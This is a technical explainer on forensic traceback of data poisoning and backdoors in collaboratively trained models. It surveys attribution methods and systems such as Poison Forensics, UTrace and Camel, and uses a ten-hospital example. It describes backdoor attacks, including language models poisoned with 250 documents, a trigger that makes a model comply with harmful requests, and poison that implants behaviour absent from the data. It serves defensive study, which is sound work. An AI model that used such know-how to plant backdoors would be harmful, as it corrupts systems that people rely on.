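# Tracing a Backdoor or Defect in a Jointly Trained Model Back to the Contributor Responsible

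## The problem: a model misbehaves and nobody may look at the data

In joint training, also known as collaborative learning, several organisations build one machine-learning model from their combined data. Hospitals and banks are the usual examples. Each may hold too few records to train a good model alone, and privacy law often forbids them to share those records with one another, so engineers have developed ways of training on data that only its owner can read. If the finished model misbehaves, the cause may lie in the records of a single contributor (an organisation or person that supplied training data), but these methods are designed to keep everyone else from reading those records.

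Traceback is the attempt to find the responsible contributor anyway. An investigator starts with an incident input, an input on which the deployed model went wrong, then looks for the training data that caused the error and for whoever supplied that data.

### Poisoning and backdoors

Training data can give a model a defect by accident, for instance when tired staff mislabel records. In poisoning, someone deliberately supplies data meant to make the model misbehave. The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. An availability attack makes the model worse at everything, and ordinary accuracy checks usually catch it. A targeted attack changes the model's answer on a few inputs the attacker chose beforehand. A backdoor attack teaches the model to misbehave whenever the input contains a chosen signal, the trigger, and to behave normally otherwise. Testers who don't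 know the trigger are unlikely to find it by chance.

NIST lists three documented cases of data poisoning outside the laboratory. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day in 2016. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails meant to mislead Gmail's spam filter. Someone also fed near-identical ransomware samples to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which then misclassified that family of ransomware. All three systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them. None was a joint project between registered partners, so the evidence for worrying about partners comes from experiments.

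Experiments suggest that an attacker needs very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed the same number of poisoned documents into each training set. Using 100 documents failed to implant the backdoor, but using 250 succeeded at every size, even though the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training data. This backdoor only made the model produce gibberish. In a separate experiment, the team fine-tuned a model to comply with harmful requests whenever a trigger appeared, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. A contributor that supplies a tiny fraction of a training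 set is therefore still a plausible suspect.

### Three ways to train on data that nobody may read

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is hardware-protected memory and computation that the machine's own operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, requires an enclave to keep data secret and to keep both data and code intact, according to *Abstraction of Trusted Execution Environments as the Missing Layer* (2025). Attestation lets remote contributors verify that they are dealing with a real enclave. The processor computes a short fingerprint of the code loaded into the enclave and signs it with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer. Each contributor checks the fingerprint against that of the agreed training program, then sends its encrypted records and a key to unlock them. Only the code inside the enclave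 handles the records in readable form, so the server's operator has only ciphertext and the contributors can't see each other's data. The finished model leaves the enclave, and *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes it as the only thing that discloses anything about the training data, although attackers can sometimes extract training examples from a model.

Widely available enclaves run on ordinary processors, while large models need graphics chips, so full-scale training entirely inside an enclave is often impractical, according to *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026). The paper's design keeps the model and the checking code inside the enclave, sends the heavy arithmetic to a fast, untrusted chip outside, and has the enclave redo a random part of the work to catch cheating.

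Secure multi-party computation (MPC) relies on the people running several servers not all conspiring, rather than on trusted hardware. Each contributor splits its records into random-looking pieces and spreads them over a few servers, typically two to four. Anyone holding too few pieces learns nothing about the records. The servers exchange messages and compute on the pieces until they hold the trained model, also in pieces. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) state the guarantee that a group of conspirators up to a fixed size can neither change the result nor learn anything beyond the output. Contributors see only their own data, server operators see no one's, and customers can query the model even though nobody holds all of it. MPC is slow. In their tests, three servers took more than nine minutes and about 155 gigabytes of traffic to make one pass over a small set of clothing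 images, for a network with only three hidden layers.

In federated learning, the contributors, called clients, never share their records. A central server sends the current model to the clients. Each client trains it on its own data and returns an update, which is a list of changes to the model's parameters. The server combines the updates, and the cycle repeats for many rounds. The server's operator therefore sees the updates and the model, while the clients see only their own data and the model as it develops. Because a malicious server can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates, many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that reveals only the sum of the updates to the server and so removes its only separate information about each client.

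### Why confidentiality and accountability pull apart

In a conventional project, an engineer who suspects the training data can inspect it. *Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mohammed, Alhadidi and Ngom, 2026) defines accountability as the ability to identify the responsible actors, inspect the evidence and justify a correction. It notes that centralised training can support all three through records of where each dataset came from, training logs and one party's control of the whole process. Confidential training removes most of this support. *Reaching Data Confidentiality and Model Accountability on the CalTrain* (Gu, Jamjoom and colleagues, 2018) describes confidentiality and accountability as conflicting goals, and presents an enclave system that tries to satisfy both by keeping a coded fingerprint of every training example.

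In the protected training system that Gu and colleagues built, attestation is meant to show that the agreed code is running, and cryptographic tags on the encrypted data show that each batch came from a registered contributor and that nobody changed it on the way. The enclave discards anything from an unregistered source. But poisoned records from a registered contributor pass all these checks, because they are exactly what the contributor sent. Gu and colleagues expect bad data from registered contributors because a contributor may poison its records on purpose or label them carelessly, or an attacker may break into an honest contributor's machines.

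*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), which proposes using enclaves to score grant applications, also warns that attestation shows that the approved model ran, but not that the model is sound or its training data unbiased. It adds that the proof is only as good as the chip manufacturer's keys and firmware.

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) has the same gap. Chaudhari and colleagues point out that its usual security definition considers an attacker who corrupts servers, but takes the contributors' datasets as given. A contributor can therefore follow the protocol exactly while supplying poisoned data. The UK Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024) says that in federated learning with privacy protections, the organisation training the model cannot assess the data's quality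 because it cannot look at the data.

Confidentiality keeps people from reading the records, but code inside the enclave or the MPC protocol can still read them, so it could screen them for poison. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), which presents a traceback method for MPC, accepts that such checks stop some attacks. They miss others, partly because whoever writes the screen has to specify what poison looks like before anyone has seen it do harm. After an incident, the investigator has an example of the harm and can use a program to search for the records that pushed the model towards it. Most traceback methods for confidential training work this way.

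### One contributor is enough

Chaudhari and colleagues measured how much damage a single contributor can do. They divided a set of handwritten digits among 20 data owners, trained one model on the combined data with standard MPC software, and gave an attacker control of one owner, who added 100 poisoned examples. The backdoor succeeded 100% of the time. A targeted attack, aimed at images chosen in advance, succeeded more than 83% of the time. They got similar results with four MPC protocols on a simpler version of the task, as one would expect, since the poison is in the data before the protocol begins.

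The backdoors were also hard to notice. On the simpler task of telling a 1 from a 7, accuracy on clean images stayed at about 99% even with ten of the 20 owners poisoned. When the team repeated the experiment with ten owners, clothing images and a neural network, one poisoned owner again achieved a 100% success rate. The model still scored about 84% on clean images, within half a point of the version hardened against poisoning. Their paper calls both kinds of attack stealthy, but that seems too strong for the targeted ones. On the 1-versus-7 task, they lowered accuracy by roughly five to ten points, which someone might have noticed.

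These are small models and small images, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a large commercial system. But the results of Souly and colleagues make it seem unlikely that scale would dilute the poison.

### Ten hospitals and a marked scan

Suppose ten hospitals want a classifier that reads chest scans. Each hospital has its own scans, each labeled with a diagnosis, and none may show them to the others. They agree on a training program, check the attestation, and send their encrypted scans to an enclave. The finished classifier does well on the test set, and the hospitals release it to clinics.

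Some months later, a radiologist at one clinic notices that the classifier has labeled a plainly abnormal scan healthy. Other misread scans turn up, all with the same small mark in one corner. When the radiologist crops the mark out, the classifier gets the scan right.

That could be a backdoor with the mark as its trigger, or it could be an accident. Perhaps an old machine at one of the ten hospitals stamps every image it takes, and that hospital uses it for routine check-ups, where nearly everyone is healthy. The classifier would then have learned to associate the stamp with healthy patients, without any attacker. In both cases, the enclave's records correctly show that the right program ran on data from ten registered hospitals.

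### What a traceback has to join together

To get from the misread scan to a hospital that deserves blame, an investigator has to establish six things in order.

1. **The incident input.** The misread scan must be a real case of something the model learned from its data. Models also make ordinary mistakes, and Rose and colleagues want a traceback service to recognise and set aside errors that have nothing to do with poisoning. A dishonest clinic could even invent an incident to frame a hospital. Their method assumes that the people reporting incidents are honest.
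2. **The influential records.** Some training scans pushed the classifier towards the wrong answer, and the investigator has to find them. Here the method can simply estimate badly. The evidence may also be gone, because a hospital has left the project or privacy law made it delete the scans.
3. **The contributor's account.** Someone must tie those scans to the account that submitted them. This is easy where the system kept the connection and close to hopeless where it kept only a sum of everyone's updates.
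4. **The person or intruder behind the account.** Scans from hospital seven's account may come from a hospital employee, from a supplier, or from a thief with the hospital's password.
5. **Intent.** The person may have planted the mark or may never have noticed it.
6. **The consequence.** The other hospitals might expel the culprit, retrain without its data, sue, or find that their agreement provides for none of this.

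Each of these can fail while the others hold. An investigator may be certain which scans caused the error but have no idea who put them there, or know who did it but be unable to show that it was deliberate. If each of the four inferences from incident to intent is right nine times in ten, and the errors are independent, all four are right only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). That is a poor basis for suing a hospital, and Rose and colleagues warn that false accusations can have legal consequences for innocent data owners.

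The terms used in this research tend to obscure the later steps. The method in Rose and colleagues gives each contributor a responsibility score, which summarises how strongly its data pushed the model towards the error, and labels contributors above a threshold malicious. The score measures the effect of the data, not who entered the records or why.

### Traceback, prevention and detection

Most work on poisoning tries to prevent it. Engineers filter suspicious examples out of the training set, or change the training so that a few bad examples have less effect. Chaudhari and colleagues take the second approach by having each contributor train its own model and the servers take a majority vote. On the 1-versus-7 task, this cut the backdoor's success to 0% with as many as nine of 20 contributors poisoned. However, when the contributors' data differed drastically, the individual models averaged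 only 17% accuracy, and the team advises against using the method in such cases. In the clothing experiment, an attack on images that were already hard to classify still succeeded 32% of the time.

Detection methods test whether a finished model contains a backdoor. NIST describes several, including one that trains thousands of comparison models to learn what a tampered one looks like. A positive result would let the ten hospitals withdraw their classifier, but they would not know whose scans to remove before training another, or whether to let all ten contribute again.

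Traceback starts after an attack has succeeded. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), from a group at the University of Chicago, proposed it for neural networks because stronger attacks routinely break new defences soon after their release, so defenders also need a way to find the source of an attack that gets through. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for federated learning, reporting that defences often do little good if the clients' data differ widely or many clients are malicious. A traceback can conveniently start from a single misclassified input, but that input may come from a patient whose illness the classifier missed.

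Tracing the problem also depends on decisions the contributors made long before the incident. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026) observes that traceback methods for federated learning typically assume that someone stored gradients during training. A gradient describes how the model should be adjusted in response to a piece of data. If the ten hospitals kept no such records and made no arrangement to seal evidence for a trusted third party, it may be impossible to trace the fault the radiologist discovered to the hospital responsible.

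## What it means for training data to cause a behaviour

In the hospital case, the investigator wants to know which training scans made the classifier call an abnormal scan healthy. Under the usual counterfactual definition, a set of training records caused the error if the model would not have made it when trained without them. Training-data attribution methods estimate such effects. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) describes the effect of removing a record as the gold standard, and most methods try to approximate that effect without removing any records.

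One can put a number on the effect. A model's loss on an input and an answer is low when the model gives that answer confidently and high when it doesn't. Take the misread scan together with the wrong answer, "healthy", call the pair x, and write L(x) for the loss. For any set S of training records:

effect of S on x = L(x) after training without S − L(x) after training on everything

A large positive effect means S made the model more likely to give the wrong answer, while an effect near zero means the model would have made the mistake without S.

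A record or contributor can appear responsible for an error it did not cause. Suppose hospital three once submitted an abnormal scan with the same corner mark and labelled it correctly. That scan resembles the incident more than any other, but it taught the classifier the right answer, so removing it would make things worse. Or suppose the classifier errs mostly on elderly patients, and most of hospital seven's patients are elderly. A classifier trained without hospital seven's data might still err just as often. A model may also memorise a record almost perfectly even though the record has no bearing on the error.

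On the other hand, the bare definition is too broad. If someone removed every scan labeled "healthy", the classifier could never answer "healthy" and the error would vanish, so all the healthy scans together count as a cause. An investigator needs a small set whose removal fixes the error and leaves the rest of the classifier's behaviour roughly unchanged.

### Why nobody simply retrains

The obvious test is to remove the suspect records and train again. Testing n records one at a time takes n training runs, and testing every possible group takes 2ⁿ, which is more than a quadrillion runs for 50 records.

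Randomness blurs the answer even when someone can afford the runs. Training usually starts from random parameter values and takes the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. If a classifier trained without hospital seven's scans gets the incident right, perhaps the removal fixed it, or perhaps a second run with those scans would have got it right too. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write f for the output of the retrained model and f̂ for a method's prediction of it, and split the expected error in two:

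average of (f̂ − f)² = (f̂ − average of f)² + variance of f

A better method can shrink the first term. The second comes from randomness in the training run, and no analysis of the data can remove it. Attribution methods therefore normally predict how a new model would behave on average, whereas an incident investigation concerns the one model that misbehaved. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing the starting values and the order of the records, so that only the data can vary. An investigator could do the same only if someone had saved those settings.

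### Estimating the effect from gradients

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied them to modern machine learning in 2017. Write θ for the model's parameters and ∇L(z) for the gradient of the loss on record z, which is the direction in parameter space that raises this loss fastest. Training looks for the θ that minimises the average loss over n records, and at that minimum the average gradient is zero. Removing z takes its share, (1/n)L(z), out of the average, so the minimum moves by some small step d. Close to the old minimum, the average gradient grows as H·d, where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. At the new minimum this has to balance the pull of the missing record:

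H·d ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z), and so d ≈ (1/n) H⁻¹∇L(z)

The loss on the incident then changes by roughly its own gradient times the step:

influence of z on x ≈ (1/n) ∇L(x) · H⁻¹∇L(z)

No retraining is needed, but the derivation assumes that the loss is convex and that training reached its minimum. Neither assumption holds for neural networks. The matrix H is also very large, so practical versions approximate it.

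TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020, needs no such assumption, because it adds up what happened during training. In plain gradient descent, each use of record z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the learning rate, or step size. That lowers the loss on the incident by about η ∇L(z)·∇L(x). Summing over the steps t that used z, with b records in each step, gives:

TracIn(z, x) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇Lₜ(z) · ∇Lₜ(x)

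The product is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that learning z also taught the model to misread the incident. A variant that takes more computation saves a few copies of the model during training, called checkpoints, and scores every record at each one, whether or not the latest steps used that record. *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) found that the checkpoint variant works better, although it is theoretically cruder. Under the original formula, two identical records can get very different scores only because they fell into different batches.

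Both methods have a blind spot that matters a great deal for poisoning. A record's gradient is a product, and one of its factors measures how wrong the model still is about that record. Once the model predicts the record confidently, this factor drops towards zero and takes the whole gradient with it. Poisoned records tend to be easy to learn, since a consistent trigger is a simple pattern. They soon have tiny gradients and get tiny scores, which Hammoudeh and Lowd call the low-loss penalty. Their remedy, gradient aggregated similarity (GAS), divides each gradient by its length:

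GAS(z, x) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) ∇Lₜ(z) · ∇Lₜ(x) / (‖∇Lₜ(z)‖ ‖∇Lₜ(x)‖)

Only the cosine of the angle between the two gradients remains at each checkpoint. It equals 1 when they point in the same direction, regardless of their lengths.

A toy model with two parameters shows the difference. Let η = 0.1 and b = 1, and compare a marked scan with an unmarked scan that is hard for the model to learn.

| | Incident | Marked scan | Hard clean scan |
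|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at checkpoint 1 | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) | (5, 0) |
| Gradient at checkpoint 2 | (0.3, 0.4) | (0.006, 0.008) | (2, 0) |
| TracIn score | | 0.5005 | 1.56 |
| GAS score | | 0.2 | 0.12 |

For the marked scan, the TracIn products are 3×0.6 + 4×0.8 = 5 and 0.3×0.006 + 0.4×0.008 = 0.005. Their sum, 5.005, multiplied by η gives a score of 0.5005. The clean scan's products are 15 and 0.6, so its score is about three times as high. But GAS ranks the marked scan first, because its gradient has cosine 1 with the incident's at both checkpoints, while the clean scan's has cosine 0.6. Influence functions use only the finished model. If checkpoint 2 were the finished model and the loss curved equally in all directions, they would score the clean scan 120 times as high as the marked scan.

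Hammoudeh and Lowd ran a similar experiment with real images. They trained networks to tell 10,000 photos of frogs and airplanes apart, and added 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained without the zeros classified handwritten digits almost at random, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an airplane, so the added zeros were overwhelmingly the cause. None of the standard estimators consistently ranked them among the five most influential records, and influence functions tended to rank frogs highly. After normalisation, every estimator ranked zeros in all top five places, and a combined measure of precision and recall improved by up to 25 times. They also deleted the top-ranked records from ordinary data with no attack and retrained. Deleting the records picked by the normalised rankings changed the chosen prediction at least as often as deleting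 those picked by the original rankings.

### Poison works as a group

TracIn's score for the marked scan in the table is partly right, since that scan did move the model less than the hard clean scan did. Its gradient was small because the model had already learned the pattern from other marked scans.

Suppose a hundred marked scans taught the classifier its error. If an investigator removes one and retrains, the other 99 still do the job, so the effect of that scan is close to zero. The same goes for each of the hundred, and a one-at-a-time test would conclude that none of them caused anything. Yet removing all of them cures the classifier. With the toy TracIn scores, the hundred scans add up to about 50, against 1.56 for the clean scan, though every one of them ranks below it. (When two hospitals each supply enough poison, the same trouble arises one level up.)

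Shan and colleagues argue that a poisoning attack needs a critical mass of records, and that the contribution of any single record is small and hard to measure. An investigator should therefore look for groups of records, without trying all 2ⁿ possible groups.

### Poison Forensics

Shan and colleagues built the first traceback system for poisoned neural networks, which finds the group of records responsible by elimination. The investigator is the model's owner or a trusted third party, who has the model, the full training set and one incident, and doesn't need to know anything about the kind of attack. Innocent records don't help an attack, so if unlearning a set of records doesn't reduce the model's confidence in the wrong answer, that set is innocent.

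1. For every record, the system estimates how the model's final layer would change if the model forgot it. It does so with an invented "no knowledge" label, an answer that gives every class the same probability. The gradient towards that label serves as the record's coordinates, so records that shaped the model in similar ways lie close together.
2. A standard clustering algorithm splits the records into two groups.
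3. The system makes the model unlearn each group by training it a little further, with the "no knowledge" label for that group and the usual labels for everything else. It then replays the incident. If the loss on the wrong answer has not risen, the group drops out.
4. The remaining records go back to step 2, until no further split or removal is possible. Whatever is left counts as the poison.

In one backdoor experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small photos, the model's loss on the wrong answer started at 0.09. Unlearning an innocent group lowered it to 0.02, because the poison then made up a larger share of the remaining data, while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The search took about three rounds on average, and about eleven for a subtler attack whose poisoned images were closer to the clean ones.

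Shan and colleagues tested nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 incidents each. Precision is the share of flagged records that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned records that the system flagged. In the clean-label attacks, the poisoned records keep their correct labels.

| Attack | Data | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital trigger (BadNet) | CIFAR-10 | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
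| Digital trigger (BadNet) | ImageNet photos | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Optimised trigger (Trojan) | Faces | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses as trigger | Faces | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Clean-label (Bullseye Polytope) | CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Clean-label (Bullseye Polytope) | ImageNet photos | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
| Clean-label (Witches' Brew) | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Clean-label (Witches' Brew) | ImageNet photos | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
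| Clean-label backdoor | Malware files | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

Influence functions had precision and recall below 69% on the first of these attacks, and on ImageNet the computation had not finished after 15 days on four GPUs. Two backdoor defences converted into tracing tools did well against digital triggers but failed against the eyeglasses trigger, where one reached 43% precision and the other found nothing.

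The poisoned records that the system missed had little effect on the eyeglasses attack. Repeating the attack without them lowered its success rate by 0.08%, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%. Someone planted the missed records to cause harm, but they were not a cause under the counterfactual definition.

The team also tested the system on ordinary mistakes and on inputs that an attacker had altered to fool a clean model, and it attributed none of these errors to poison. But it would presumably flag accidental flaws in the training data. If one hospital's old machine stamps every healthy scan, for example, those scans are as responsible for the resulting error as deliberate poison would be.

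Attackers who know about the tracing system might try to evade it. Shan and colleagues tried making poisoned records resemble clean ones, surrounding them with harmless decoys, splitting them into separate groups and combining two attacks. These tactics mostly weakened the attack, often until it failed, while tracing accuracy fell only a little. The researchers put the loss at under four points, which slightly understates it, since precision falls from 99.8% to 94.1% in one of their tables.

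These are very good results, but the conditions were favourable. In the attacks with triggers on images, a tenth of the training set was poisoned, far more than the 250 documents that sufficed for Souly and colleagues. The investigator could also read every record, which confidential training rules out. Even at 99.5% precision, with 5,000 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, the system would wrongly flag about 25 images, each supplied by some contributor.

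### Attribution for language models

Since 2025, research has concentrated on language models, where the training sets are much larger and the estimates much less reliable. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom) made the biggest advance in accuracy. It works backwards through every training step to compute exactly how the output would respond to a small change in each record's weight in training. To check the predictions, Ilyas and Engstrom retrained the model many times, each time leaving out a different random 1% of the training set. They then measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss, which is 1 for a perfect ordering and around 0 for guesswork. On CIFAR-10 their method scored 0.96, against 0.25 for earlier methods. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, it scored 0.97 and the earlier methods did no better than chance.

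For each output under investigation, the calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is a lot for someone studying thousands of outputs, and *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to handle many at once. It may be acceptable for a traceback that starts from a single incident, and compute would not be my main doubt about *MAGIC* as a forensic tool.

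Randomly deleting 1% of the records removes only about 1% of any poisoned records, so these tests don't show how well the method predicts the effect of removing all of them. Its predictions also became less accurate as the deletions approached 20% of the data, because the method extrapolates linearly from small changes.

Methods that follow the training run and need less computation, such as TracIn, assume plain gradient descent, but engineers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each step based on earlier gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues corrected the formula in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) and compared its estimates with retraining runs that left a record out of a single training step. For a small Llama model, the correction raised the rank correlation between the two from 0.33 to 0.67 at the lowest learning rate, but only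 from 0.16 to 0.28 at the highest. The estimates also get worse the longer training continues after the model has seen the record, so they are less reliable for poison introduced early. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies that found only a weak link between influence estimates and the effect of actually filtering or reweighting a language model's data.

The estimates are even less accurate for poison, because it comes in many copies and can sit among harmless documents that resemble it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured both effects by fine-tuning a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact. With one document per fact, TRAK, a leading gradient method, found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%. Adding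 documents that copied the wording of the question but not its answer reduced the share to almost zero. Plain keyword search did better than the gradient methods, but only because the invented facts contained distinctive words.

The low-loss penalty was again part of the problem. If the model gives a word probability p, the gradient of the standard loss contains the factor (1 − p), which cuts the contribution of a word predicted with 99% confidence to a hundredth. Yu and colleagues removed that factor and scored each document by its ten most influential words instead of its average. The share of correct documents rose by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. On a separate benchmark, they deleted the top-ranked documents and retrained. With TRAK, accuracy dropped by 8% when the factor was included and by 40% when it was removed. They still advise caution in high-stakes uses,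 and they tested only one-word answers.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) also tested these tools on a backdoor, using 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned so that a trigger changed the sentiment of the model's reply. Gradient methods did poorly because the poisoned examples were nearly identical to the clean ones. A method that combines gradients with the model's internal representations found the poisoned examples with almost 100% precision.

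*Beware What You Autocomplete* presents CodeTracer, a system that uses no gradients. It starts from insecure code produced by a poisoned coding assistant. A separate language model describes the flaw, a search narrows the training files to those with similar code, and the language model judges whether each one contains the same flaw. For most attacks, the tests hid 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean files, a far smaller share than in Shan and colleagues' image experiments, and the paper reports high accuracy with few false identifications. But CodeTracer searches only for similarity in meaning. An honest programmer may have written the same insecure code, and CodeTracer does not check whether the model would have behaved differently without that file. An investigator could use it to shortlist files, then test them by unlearning or retraining.

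*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever of the many attribution methods supports their claim and ignore the others' negative results.

### When the behaviour appears nowhere in the data

In the hospital example, the poisoned scans show the mark and carry the label "healthy", so anyone who read them would see the connection. In *Winter Soldier*, however, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) trained language models of up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response to a secret prompt without including the prompt and response in the training data. They chose the poisoned text so that training on it would push the model's parameters in the same direction as training on the secret prompt and response. The poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training data, and the models'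 scores on ordinary benchmarks barely changed.

Their purpose was benign, since a data owner could plant such text and later test whether a company had trained on the data. The secret response consists of words and word fragments chosen at random from a vocabulary of 49,136, so a model that never saw the poison has about one chance in 2,500 of placing any given one among its top 20 guesses. For the largest model, the probability of getting the observed result by luck was about 10⁻⁵⁵. This is about as strong as evidence of causation gets, and it doesn't depend on any record resembling the behaviour. But it shows only that the poisoned set as a whole had its effect, and doesn't rank the records in it.

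The amount of poison mattered more than its share of the data, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues. When the team quadrupled the training data but kept the poison at around 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the share of the secret that appeared among the model's top guesses fell only from 25% to 20%.

A search for similar text should fail here in principle, but it might work in practice because the sample of poisoned text in the paper repeats fragments of the secret response, though not all of it. A basic quality filter also caught all of the poison, which reads as gibberish. Gradient methods should work better, since the poison works by imitating the gradient of the secret and GAS measures that kind of alignment, but Bouaziz and colleagues did not try to trace individual records.

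Shan and colleagues' results on images give some reason for optimism. In their Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew experiments, the poisoned images were correctly labelled and altered too slightly to see, and the model misclassified an unaltered photo. An expert comparing the poisoned images with that photo would have found nothing suspicious, but the system identified the poisoned images with at least 98.4% precision.

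## From influential examples to a named contributor

Training-data attribution gives every scan a score, but the ten hospitals need a responsibility score for each hospital, which measures how strongly its data pushed the model towards the error. Ideally this score would equal the counterfactual effect of the hospital's whole dataset, which is how much the loss on the wrong answer would rise if the model were trained without that data. Measuring this for all ten hospitals takes at least ten more training runs, and a run under secure multi-party computation (MPC) can last weeks. Investigators therefore have to estimate it, either by combining the scores of a hospital's individual scans or by making the finished model unlearn one hospital's data and checking whether the error goes away.

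### Why neither the sum nor the mean works

The sum of a hospital's TracIn scores estimates how much its scans lowered the loss on the wrong answer over the whole of training. Summing gradient aggregated similarity (GAS) scores doesn't give this estimate, because GAS ignores the lengths of the gradients. A scan that barely moved the model counts as much as one that moved it a lot, so the sum mostly reflects how many scans the hospital has. The mean doesn't depend on the number of scans, but a few poisoned scans among thousands of clean ones barely change it.

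Suppose, for illustration, that similarity scores run from −1 to 1. Clean scans average 0.02 and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, while every poisoned scan scores 0.9. Hospital two is honest and ordinary. Hospital four poisoned five of its 5,000 scans, or 0.1%. Hospital six is honest but ten times as large. Hospital nine is also honest, but its patients resemble the one in the incident, so its scans average 0.03.

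| Hospital | Scans | Sum of scores | Mean score | Mean of the 32 highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (ordinary) | 5,000 | 100 | 0.0200 | 0.30 |
| Four (0.1% poisoned) | 5,000 | 104 | 0.0209 | 0.40 |
| Six (large) | 50,000 | 1,000 | 0.0200 | 0.37 |
| Nine (similar patients) | 5,000 | 150 | 0.0300 | 0.31 |

The sum ranks hospital six first simply because that hospital is large. The mean ranks hospital nine first, since the five poisoned scans raise hospital four's mean by less than 0.001. Only the last column ranks hospital four first.

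Rose and colleagues built their traceback method, UTrace, on that last column. In the first version of their paper, from September 2024, the responsibility score of contributor i is

sᵢ = (1/k) × (sum of the k highest scores among contributor i's records)

The choice of k is a compromise. With k = 1, a single odd but innocent scan could determine which contributor is named, and with k equal to the size of the dataset, the score is again the mean. On the CIFAR-10 photos, k = 32 worked well for several attacks. Values below 16 did worse, and at 64 and above the ranking of contributors got much worse for one backdoor attack.

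Hospital six still scores uncomfortably close to hospital four. The top 32 of 50,000 honest scores will usually be higher than the top 32 of 5,000, because a larger set tends to contain more extreme scores. Using only the top scores reduces the penalty for contributing more data but doesn't remove it. Rose and colleagues divided their data almost evenly, so their experiments don't show how much this matters. A project whose partners contributed very different amounts of data would probably have to compare each partner's dataset with honest datasets of the same size as its own.

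Scoring whole contributors also protects patients' privacy, because UTrace reveals only the contributors' scores. If the investigator published a score for every scan, someone could use the scores to work out whether a particular patient's scan was in the training set.

### Camel: unlearn each contributor in turn

Lycklama, Küchler and colleagues (2022), in *Cryptographic Auditing for Collaborative Learning*, set out to trace failures in models trained under MPC back to the responsible party. Their system, Camel, estimates the counterfactual directly:

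1. After training, the servers make one copy of the finished model for each contributor, and each copy unlearns that contributor's data.
2. When someone reports an incident, the servers run it through all the copies.
3. The contributor's score is the rise in the loss on the wrong answer. If the copy that has unlearned hospital four now reads the scan correctly, hospital four becomes the suspect.

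Lycklama and colleagues use the approximate unlearning that Shan and colleagues apply to groups of records, with the same "no knowledge" label. In a simplified analysis of this step, Rose and colleagues consider a trigger that appears in no clean record. If one contributor supplied all the poison, unlearning its data lowers the probability of the attacker's answer to 1/C, where C is the number of possible answers. With ten answers, a probability of 99.9% falls to 10%, and the model's loss on that answer rises from 0.001 to 2.3. Unlearning an innocent contributor's data does not change the model's answer.

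Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Reveals the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, proposed much the same test for the separate datasets used to train a language model. Their method, UnTrac, unlearns each dataset by gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on that dataset, and then measures how much the model's predictions change.

This approach depends on unlearning a contributor's data having roughly the same effect as removing it from training. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) tested several practical unlearning methods on image classifiers and language models and found that they failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning attack, even with a relatively large compute budget. This is a serious concern for repairing a model by unlearning, but less so for traceback, because the copy of the model with the guilty contributor's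 data unlearned only has to change more than the other copies do. An investigator who requires the error to disappear completely, however, may clear a guilty contributor.

### How UTrace gets its scores without the data

UTrace has to do most of its work during training, before anyone knows that there will be an incident. The servers build up a record, and each of them holds only random-looking pieces of it.

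**Checkpoints.** The servers save the model and the current learning rate at 50 evenly spaced points in training. Nobody knows in advance when the model will learn the attack, and Rose and colleagues concede that even spacing may be a poor choice if this happens very early or very late. Their formula makes the late case worse because it weights each checkpoint by its learning rate. They cut that rate to a tenth after 10 of the 30 passes over the data and reduce it again later, so the first third of training has about nine-tenths of the weight in the score.

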